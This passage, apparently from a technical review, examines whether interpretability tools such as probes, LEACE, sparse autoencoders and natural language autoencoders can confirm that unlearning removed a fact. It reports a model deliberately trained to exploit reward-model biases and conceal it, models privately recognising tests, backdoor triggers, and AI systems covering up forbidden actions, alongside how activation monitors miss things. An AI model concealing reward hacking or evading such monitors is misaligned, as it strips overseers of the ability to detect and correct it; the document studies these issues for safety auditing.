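The following month, Cammarata's colleagues published measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Each layer of such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For every token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. They left a shared expert, which is always active, unchanged. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

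Tigges and colleagues then looked at what the strong activations do by tracing which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output. They grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one with far more effect than the rest. They compared their results with random directions, the kind of baseline Méloux and colleagues ask for. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

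AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a judge model used it in three ways:

- It predicted whether the neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It estimated the neuron's activation token by token. Using these estimates in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage that switching the neuron off had caused, out of the damage that could be repaired. This test covered only strong activations.
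- It wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass with a vague description, because the comparison is with random text. For example, the description "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responds only to Denver. The second and third tests are harder to pass with a description this vague.

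### Reading what a neuron adds

The studies so far mostly classified neurons by what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what each neuron contributes to the output. Both worked at Anthropic, Shone as a fellow, so their post is a useful check from outside Goodfire.

They used the J-lens, a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced that July. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains it, researchers nudge the residual stream at some layer and record how the final layer moves in response. They average over many prompts to get a matrix J, which describes that layer's typical influence on the end of the network. If a neuron adds the vector w, then Jw estimates its typical effect on the final layer, and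 the score

uₜ · Jw

estimates how far it raises token t, where uₜ is the vector that the model uses to score that token. The tokens with the highest scores give a rough reading of what the neuron adds.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An inspector who looked only at what activates the neuron would call it polysemantic, but would find a single concept by looking at what it adds. The neuron's existing automated description does not mention "John".

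Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. These findings make the residual stream easier to search. It has infinitely many directions, but the neurons' own vectors give an inspector a finite list to start with, and the inspector does not need a different dictionary for each layer.

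The researchers also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, which fits the evidence that answers have several sources. However, the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. In the Brandvold case, an inspector might find readable neurons for Namibia, novelists and capital cities, and still have to work out whether together they produce "Windhoek".

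### The replies

Some researchers doubted that the essay changed much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone can name a neuron's main job without knowing how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer. The dispute also has a commercial side, since OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

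The most informative reply so far tested whether the sparsity result holds for other models. The group that writes as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, examined 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of ordinary ("dense") models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's open family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

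| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A full account of one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model would involve 286,000 neurons, even if each had a perfect description. Reading these descriptions at five seconds each would take a person about 400 hours for a single token. Part of the rise may come from the test itself, because larger models have a lower loss and 2.9% of it is a smaller allowance in absolute terms.

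The same group questioned how far the Goodfire result depends on the choice of model. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. When the group counted it, the Tigges rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The group also found that neurons in experts look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested.

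Readability also depends on the text that researchers use. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the Goodfire results rest on, and wants tests on gibberish, jailbreak prompts, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn within the prompt. The post includes no experiment, but Shone and Dunlap cite some supporting evidence, a 2021 study in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. This matters for removing knowledge because descriptions based on ordinary web text may leave out a specialised subject that rarely appears there.

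### Is there room for a missing topic?

Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the model Cammarata audited, has 442,368 neurons according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, and so 884,736 poles, two per neuron. If his figures also apply to this model, 2–4% of those poles, or about 18,000 to 35,000, remain unexplained. Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 neurons to control their grammar task, so the unexplained poles could easily hold a topic that was supposed to have been removed.

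The unexplained poles are probably not a random sample, because a pole that responds only to a rare subject gives the person or agent describing it very few examples. Rare subjects are often the ones that developers want to remove, so knowledge of them may be more likely to go unnoticed among these poles. If the sample were random, a topic that used 100 poles would have only two to four of them in the unexplained part, and the inspector could find the others in the readable part. The size of the unexplained part alone therefore does not make it a likely hiding place.

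A topic could also be represented within the readable 90%, by a neuron that mainly responds to something else. Tigges and colleagues report a Colorado neuron that also responds, rarely, to tornadoes. They found that neurons have most of their effect in roughly the most positive 3% and most negative 3% of their activations. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, the most positive 3% is 300 million tokens. If 1,000 of those tokens concern Brandvold, they make up one in 300,000 of the neuron's strong positive activations. An inspector who samples 1,000 of these activations at random has about a 0.3% chance of seeing one that concerns her, and would need to sample about 900,000 for a 95% chance. Looking at the very strongest activations would help only if some of them concerned Brandvold.

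Weak activations are harder still to rule out, because the 2.9% figure is an average over all kinds of text. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the average loss is 2, so that a 2.9% rise is 0.058. Suppose also that setting the weak activations to zero cuts the probability of "Windhoek" from 0.9 to 0.0001. The loss on that token then rises by

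ln(0.9 / 0.0001) ≈ 9.1.

If one token in a million depends on the fact, losing the fact completely raises the average by 0.0000091, about one six-thousandth of the rise that Tigges and colleagues measured. Losing a whole subject that accounts for one token in a thousand would add only 0.0091, so a rise of 2.9% could include the loss of that entire subject.

Models may not keep rare facts in their weak activations, but if they did, the average loss could not reveal it. An inspector could test this directly by setting the weak activations to zero and asking the model about Brandvold. They would have to use the original model, since the edited one may give no answer whether or not the weak activations are set to zero. The question is more pressing after unlearning, because an edit might weaken a neuron's strong response to her name without removing the connection behind it. The neuron would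 then drop out of any list based on strong activations, but a little fine-tuning might restore its strong response.

### Readable parts and a complete inventory

A sample of neurons can support the claim that most neurons can be described, because that claim is about typical neurons. The claim that nothing about Brandvold remains covers every place where the model could store the fact, so a single exception would make it false. Raising the share of readable neurons from 90% to 99% would greatly strengthen the claim about typical neurons, but it would not establish that nothing about Brandvold remains.

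Even a description of every neuron could miss the fact. A clean reference model would probably also have neurons for Namibia and for novelists, with the same descriptions. Only in the original model does Brandvold's name activate the right ones, and this depends on the weights that connect them. Closely related subjects are harder still, because Cammarata counts a neuron as readable when the things it responds to belong together. A neuron that handles both ordinary and dangerous virology would therefore count as readable, and an inspector who found it after unlearning could not tell from its description which of the two it still served.

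Neurons are also only part of the model. In Llama-2-7B, about a third of the weights in each layer belong to the attention heads, some of which help to retrieve facts. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the residual stream probably compresses many features into overlapping directions, although the neurons do not. She reasons that the stream has much more need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, researchers could read most neurons and still face the problem of overlapping directions in the stream.

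Combinations of neurons may matter as well, though Cammarata concedes that how much they matter is still an open question. Qwen3-8B alone has about 98 billion pairs of neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One likely reason is that a classifier can combine weak signals from many neurons that an inspector would not pick out individually.

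Testing every neuron still requires choosing inputs. *Neuron Persona Library* describes an experiment that pushed each neuron of Qwen3-8B up and then down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. The experiment used only this prompt, and the paper notes that a neuron may act differently on others.

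Readable neurons are much more useful for showing that knowledge is still present. If an inspector finds a neuron that responds to Brandvold's name and adds "Windhoek", and switching it off changes the answer, they have good evidence that the model still holds the fact. They can also run the same text through checkpoints from before and after an edit and compare the two neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their originals in this way, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Their neuron-level study of unlearned models suggested that most of the methods they tested hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

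## What do probes, sparse autoencoders and verbal readouts miss?

Shone and Dunlap note that most tools for inspecting a model rely on a learned dictionary of features, on directions in the residual stream, or on a separate model that describes activations in ordinary language. Few work neuron by neuron. An inspector could use any of these three kinds of tool to check whether an edited model still holds Ilse Brandvold's birthplace. How much the inspector learns depends on how the tool works, and even more on whether it finds anything.

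### What a probe reads

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read a concept from a model's activations. Usually the inspector records the activation vector h at one layer for many prompts, labels each prompt, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes close to 1 when the concept is present and to 0 when it is absent. The model's own weights do not change. The probe is linear, because it depends on h only through the weighted sum w·h + b.

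A single fact is hard to probe for. If every training prompt concerns Brandvold and carries the label "Windhoek", the probe can learn to output "Windhoek" whatever h is. It is better to train the probe on the birthplaces of many other people and then apply it to Brandvold. This also takes a lot of prompts. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-2-7B, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of almost any set of up to 4,097 points. Perfect accuracy on a few thousand training prompts is therefore no evidence that h encodes birthplaces, and the probe has to be judged by its accuracy on new prompts.

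If the probe does output Windhoek for new prompts about Brandvold, the inspector still has to rule out simpler explanations. The prompt may contain a clue, such as a mention of the Namib desert, or the result may be a fluke. Méloux and colleagues attribute the famous false positive in a dead salmon's brain scan to running many tests without correcting for their number. An inspector who tests all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B at the usual 5% threshold has about an 81% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an interpretability finding as a statistical estimate and test it against an explicit alternative. For a removal claim, the natural alternative is a clean reference model given the same prompts.

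A probe may also rely on features that only correlate with the concept. Researchers already expected this when the concept's own features were too weak to predict the label well. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that it can happen even when those features alone give 100% accuracy.

The reason lies in how classifiers learn. When several boundaries separate the examples perfectly, standard training tends towards the one with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. Take activations with two coordinates, one for Brandvold and one for Namibia, each measured from its average:

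| Passage | Brandvold | Namibia |
|---|---|---|
| About her, set in Namibia | 1 | 1 |
| About her, set elsewhere | 3 | −1 |
| About someone else, set elsewhere | −1 | −1 |
| About someone else, set in Namibia | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses only the Brandvold coordinate separates the first two rows from the last two with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally scores the rows at √2, √2, −√2 and −√2, so its margin is about 1.41. Training therefore favors the probe that also uses the Namibia coordinate. Both probes classify every row correctly, so their accuracy doesn't show which one the inspector has.

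Suppose an edit sets the Brandvold coordinate to zero everywhere, half of the passages are about her, and 90% of the passages in each half follow the usual pattern (the first and third rows). The probe now depends on the Namibia coordinate alone and is still right 90% of the time. Retraining it on the edited model would not help, because the Namibia coordinate still predicts the label, and the inspector would wrongly report that a trace of Brandvold remains.

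The same weakness affects methods that use probes to remove a concept. Null-space projection trains a probe, deletes the direction that the probe uses, and repeats. In the table, the first round turns the first and third rows into (0, 0) and the other two into (2, −2) and (−2, 2). This destroys the Namibia coordinate in nine passages out of ten and leaves the Brandvold coordinate readable in the tenth. A second round reduces everything to zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that the damage from the first round is permanent in general, and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the representation.

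Kumar and colleagues ran experiments on natural language inference, sentiment analysis, mentions in tweets and a synthetic task. As the concept to be removed became more correlated with the main task, null-space projection removed more of what the main task needed, until the classifier was guessing at random. When they applied projection to a classifier that did not use the concept, the resulting classifier either used it or was less accurate. They also tested adversarial removal, which trains the main classifier and a probe against each other. On most datasets, it left about as much of the concept as ordinary training did.

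A failed probe is even weaker evidence. It shows that this type of classifier could not read the concept at this layer on these inputs. The concept might be in an earlier layer, especially since neighbouring layers often cancel part of each other's output. If the concept is a person, it might appear only when the prompt uses her full name. The test might also be too small. With 100 new prompts split evenly between two classes, accuracy varies by chance by about 10 percentage points either way, so a probe with a true accuracy of 55% can't be reliably distinguished from guessing.

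The inspector should at least run the same procedure on the original model, where the fact is known to be present. If the probe fails there too, its failure on the edited model is not evidence that the edit removed the fact. Even a probe that passes this check may fail on the edited model because the edit only moved the information into a form that the probe cannot read. Probes failed on models edited with RMU, for instance, but a later attack on the activations succeeded.

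### What linear erasure guarantees

Any probe may miss something, so it would be useful to know that every probe of a given kind must fail. For linear probes, *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives an exact condition under which they all fail and a formula that meets it.

Let X be the activation vector and Z the class that the probe is meant to predict. LEACE's main theorem covers every convex loss, a family that includes the usual training losses for classifiers. No linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess if and only if

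E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i.

All classes must have the same average activation or, equivalently, no coordinate of X can have any covariance with Z. When this holds, the paper says that X "linearly guards" Z.

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation. When the loss is convex, averaging the outputs within each class before computing the loss cannot increase it, so the predictor's loss is at least as high as it would be if every example were replaced by its class average. If all classes have the same average, this replacement gives the predictor the same input every time, so it can do no better than a constant predictor.

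To reach that state, LEACE replaces each activation x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

The matrix W "whitens" the activations, rescaling them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally. P picks out the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from x. Of all affine edits (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that achieve the guarantee, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a yes-or-no concept, the edit removes at most one direction in the whitened space. *LEACE* applies the edit to every layer in turn to treat a whole network, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing.

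A nonlinear reader can get round the guarantee with just two variables. Let A and B each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and suppose that a model encodes a person's birthplace in whether they match:

| A | B | Birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Windhoek |
| −1 | −1 | Windhoek |
| 1 | −1 | Elsewhere |
| −1 | 1 | Elsewhere |

This is the exclusive-or function with its answers swapped. Both birthplaces have the average (0, 0), so the data already satisfy the condition and LEACE changes nothing. But the product AB gives the right answer every time. Two simple neurons can compute it too, because

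max(0, A + B) + max(0, −A − B)

equals 2 for Windhoek and 0 for anywhere else. In a language model, the next layer has thousands of neurons that could do something similar.

*LEACE* argues that a model cannot use a concept if no classifier in some family can detect it, provided that the family is expressive enough compared with the model. Linear classifiers are not expressive enough for a network full of nonlinear neurons. The paper argues on empirical grounds that nonlinear erasure may still be unnecessary in practice, because networks seem to encode many features in linear subspaces. That is reasonable for concepts that a model learned in the ordinary way, but less reassuring if a developer trained the model specifically to defeat linear probes, since whatever survives such training may well be nonlinear.

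The guarantee is also narrower than "linear probes fail" suggests, because it concerns average loss, not the number of correct answers. In the exclusive-or table, the linear rule "answer Windhoek if A + B is greater than 1" is right in three cases out of four, while a constant guess is right in two. Under any convex loss, the loss from the rule's one mistake is large enough to cancel this gain. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that even when the averages are equal, a linear score may still tend to rank examples of one class above those of the other.

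The Brandvold passages show how large this effect can be. With the frequencies given earlier, LEACE changes the first coordinate of the four rows to −0.2, 1.8, 0.2 and −1.8, and the second to the same numbers with the opposite sign. The average for each class is now zero, and a probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. Yet guessing "Brandvold" whenever the first coordinate is negative is right 90% of the time.

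A concept that is guarded over all inputs can still be readable within a subset of them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes a global constraint from one that holds within each stratum of a task. In the exclusive-or example, an inspector who looks only at prompts where A is 1 can read the birthplace from B with an ordinary linear probe. Similarly, a model might pass a test on mixed prompts but fail one on biographical questions alone. Distributional erasure methods aim for full statistical independence between the activation and the concept, a stronger condition that would prevent any reader, linear or not, from recovering the concept from the activation.

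LEACE inserts an edit between layers and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the checkpoint can remove the edit or read the activations just before it. This would be true even if the edited activations were statistically independent of the erased concept. For checking a removal claim, linear guardedness is therefore useful only as an upper limit on what linear probes can find on the sampled prompts.

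### Features that never get a dictionary entry

A probe finds only what the inspector thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, because it learns its own list of features from a large set of activations. It has two steps:

f = max(0, Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The first step turns the activation h into a long list f of non-negative numbers, one for each dictionary item. The second rebuilds the activation by adding up the items' directions, which are the columns of W_d, in those amounts. In the classic version, training minimises

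‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many items at once, and λ sets how heavily. The columns of W_d have length 1, since otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making f small and the columns long. Someone then reads the passages that activate an item most strongly and gives it a name.

If one item responds to Brandvold's name, and subtracting it from the activations changes the model's answer, the model very probably still represents her. The absence of such an item is much weaker evidence that the model no longer does, and the loss explains why.

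Take a feature of strength s whose direction is at right angles to everything else. If an item represents it with activation a, the cost on that token is (s − a)² + λa. The best choice is a = s − λ/2, and compared with leaving the feature out, this saves

(s − λ/2)².

If s is below λ/2, the best choice is zero, and the feature stays entirely in the reconstruction error however much data the autoencoder trains on. An unlearning edit that merely weakens a feature can therefore push s below λ/2, so that the item's activation drops to zero while the information remains in the model.

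A sparse autoencoder can also miss strong features if they are rare. Representing a feature that is active on a share p of tokens lowers the average loss by only p(s − λ/2)². The dictionary has a fixed number of entries, and training tends to fill them with the features that lower the loss most. A feature that appears on one token in a thousand lowers it a thousand times as much as an equally strong one that appears on one in a million, so a single novelist's birthplace is unlikely to get an entry.

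Anything without a dictionary entry ends up in the unexplained part, h − ĥ, which has room for many facts. Suppose a dictionary misses 10% of the total squared length of the activations, and the Brandvold fact is active on one token in a million, where it makes up 1% of the squared length. The fact then accounts for one part in 100 million of the total, so the unexplained part could hold ten million facts of that size.

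An inspector can check whether this has happened by replacing h with ĥ at the chosen layer of the original model and asking it where Brandvold was born. If the model stops answering "Windhoek" but gives that answer again once the inspector adds the error back, the dictionary is missing something the model needs for this fact. That dictionary would be useless for checking whether an edit removed the fact.

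Other gaps come from how dictionaries divide up features. A small dictionary may have one item for Namibia, while a larger one has separate items for the country's cities, politics and wildlife. Researchers call this feature splitting. An inspector who switches off one of the narrower items has not switched off the model's whole concept of Namibia. No dictionary size gives the correct division.

Absorption is worse, because it makes a correctly named item fail to respond in the cases that matter. Every mention of Windhoek is also a mention of Namibia. Suppose the model adds one direction of length 1 for Namibia and another, at right angles, for Windhoek. A dictionary with one item for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ when the text mentions the city. A dictionary whose Windhoek item points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same vector by activating that item alone at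 strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The second dictionary has the lower loss, so training favours it. Its Namibia item then responds to Swakopmund and the national parks but not to Windhoek, and an inspector who relies on the item's name will conclude that a text mentioning Windhoek has nothing to do with Namibia.

Sparse autoencoder training is also unstable. Two dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random starting weights each contain many items with no close match in the other. An item may therefore be missing from one dictionary by chance. Training several dictionaries helps recover such items, but not features that the loss discourages in every run.

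The best evidence of such a gap comes from a model in which researchers knew what there was to find. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other Anthropic researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

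Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on generic text and gave it to AI agents investigating why a model behaved oddly. The agents found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them, although the model had learned it. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an autoencoder whose training text included the invented documents. So an autoencoder trained on ordinary web text would probably have no feature for Brandvold, whether or not the model retained knowledge of her. For that absence to be informative, the inspector would have to train the autoencoder on the material that the developer wants removed.

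In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. The main test was to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than linear probes on the raw activations, and the team put less work into sparse autoencoders afterwards. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six others, described the team's wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure its progress.

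The test measured detection of a broad, common concept, so it provides little direct evidence about rare facts. But it shows that turning activations into a readable list can lose information that a much simpler tool would have kept. However, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and propose a new "turn-averaged" version.

### Describing activations in sentences

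A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with a paragraph of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector, inserted into its prompt where a token would normally go, and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only that description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

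‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction. The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is perfect.

Unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense, because the verbalizer had never received a mid-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model might be attending to at the end of each one. Fine-tuning both halves on these summaries gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

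The method has produced some real discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as though the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. The researchers looked for the cause and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

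In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it instead of the tool's result. A separate method, which traces how features affect the output, supported the same explanation.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model had never mentioned a test in writing. When the researchers made prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed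 the same.

Agents with the verbalizer found the root cause of the misalignment in the misaligned version of Haiku even without access to the training data, which no earlier tool had reliably allowed. Some descriptions named the invented Oxford study. According to Noqta, agents with this tool identified the hidden motive 12–15% of the time, versus under 3% for the baselines.

That is a clear improvement, but most audits still missed something known to be there. Suppose an inspector thinks a concept is equally likely to remain or to be gone. If their procedure finds a remaining concept 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability that the concept remains from 50% to only 46%. An inspector who already knows which fact to look for should do better than agents who had to guess what was wrong, though nobody has measured by how much.

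### Why a fluent description can mislead

The descriptions are easy to read partly because the verbalizer first learned to imitate texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, and it kept their style through later training. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote those texts from the passages, without seeing any activations. The training objective rewards a description if the reconstructor can rebuild the vector from it, whether or not the description is true. It therefore does not penalize a false detail if the rebuilt vector is still roughly correct.

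The verbalizer often adds false details. Reading activations from a text on Korean historical records, it referred to a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about particulars, and that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. This is a problem for inspectors, who need reliable particulars. They could fairly safely trust a readout that a passage is about a Namibian writer, but the verbalizer may have made up a detail such as "Windhoek".

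Some checks help a little in telling true claims from false ones. True claims tend to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description also harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. The researchers could measure these effects only for claims about the input text, which they could check against the text itself, whereas there is no such text to check for claims about what the model knows.

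They also tested causal influence. When the model was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, at least for a plan that is active at that moment.

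The verbalizer's starting weights are a further complication for unlearned models. The verbalizer begins as a copy of a language model and keeps that model's knowledge, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could infer more than the activation contains. A verbalizer started from the original model still encodes Brandvold's birthplace, so it may write "Windhoek" when the activation encodes only her name. One started from the edited model may have inherited the suppression and be unable to produce the word even when the activation encodes it. Because neither version is conclusive alone, a careful inspector would want both, along with the same tests on people whose birthplaces the model never learned.

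The descriptions are also incomplete. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. As with a dictionary's error, that remainder may contain rare facts, because training barely rewards the verbalizer for mentioning a fact that has little effect on the reconstruction.

In one evaluation, which tests whether a model will resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. This suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own text. Most of the 50 sampled tokens fell outside the short remark, but even tokens right next to it had descriptions that did not mention a test.

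The choice of layer matters as much for verbalizers as it does for probes. On the misaligned model, a verbalizer trained just before the middle layer mentioned reward-model bias, while one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. A model may also hold information that it cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, might be unable to state the trigger even though other tools can detect it.

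An exhaustive search would take too much compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Each description also covers only one layer.

An inspector could ask about Brandvold directly using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. But the question itself can influence the answer. "Was she born in Windhoek?" could produce a yes because of the wording alone, whatever the activation contains. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewordings shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction, and one oracle produced a confident explanation unrelated to the text.

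Lenses such as the J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons, take less compute and are less able to make things up, because they read off tokens with a fixed matrix. But some of the token positions averaged to make the J-lens add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, fits a matrix to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. It then filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. However, a linear map can miss the same information as a linear probe, and each filter could remove a rare but genuine signal.

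### Anthropic's change of direction

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed its priorities over the past year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models think at other levels of abstraction.

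Part of the reason is that the full account has proved difficult, while turning activations into text has proved tractable. The other part is how newer models behave. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If less of the thinking appears in writing, developers need some way to watch the activations. Lindsey also points to incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Reading activations can help investigators find out what the model was thinking when it acted.

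Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors it runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

This is a sensible direction for monitoring, but it takes the field further from the inventory of a model's contents needed to support a claim of removal. A monitor covers a vast number of conversations, so it can miss a behaviour many times and still catch it eventually. Repetition helps much less in checking that a model has lost Brandvold's birthplace, because if the fact lies outside a dictionary, or in a form that a verbalizer cannot express, the tool will miss it on every prompt.

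## What does erasure look like in a small network that can be read completely?

When a probe, a dictionary or a verbalizer finds nothing, the fact may be gone or the tool may have missed it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoided this ambiguity by studying networks so small that a person can read every weight. They taught each network a few artificial concepts, erased one or two with methods that developers also use on large models, and examined what had happened to the weights that encoded the erased concepts.

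### A formula in the weights

Each network has two layers and learns to tell whether a logical formula is true. Its inputs are variables that are either on (1) or off (0). One of the formulas was

(x₆ ∧ x₁₅ ∧ x₁₁ ∧ x₁₀) ∨ (x₉ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₀ ∧ x₇) ∨ (x₁₂ ∧ x₅ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₁₄ ∧ x₁ ∧ x₁₃ ∧ x₈),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true when all four variables of at least one clause are on. A clause plays the part of a concept, so erasing the first clause corresponds to removing Brandvold's birthplace from a language model.

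The method for reading these networks comes from *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025). They call it combinatorial interpretability because they sort the weights by sign and look for patterns. Each clause has a code that runs across several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several codes, which makes the neurons polysemantic. A reader can still see which variables belong together because every first-layer weight connects a neuron to one named variable. Adler and colleagues recovered the formula from the weights.

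The first layer has two kinds of neurons. A positive neuron pushes the network towards "yes" when it detects a complete clause. Suppose one has a weight of 1 on each variable in the first two clauses and a bias (a constant added to the sum) of −3. If all four variables in the first clause are on, it outputs 4 − 3 = 1. But it also outputs 1 if two variables from each clause are on, even though the right answer is then "no".

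Negative neurons cancel such false alarms. In an example from Adler and colleagues, the weights are −1, −1, −1 and +2, with a bias of +1. Applied to the first clause, with the +2 on x₁₀, this neuron computes

max(0, 2x₁₀ − x₆ − x₁₅ − x₁₁ + 1).

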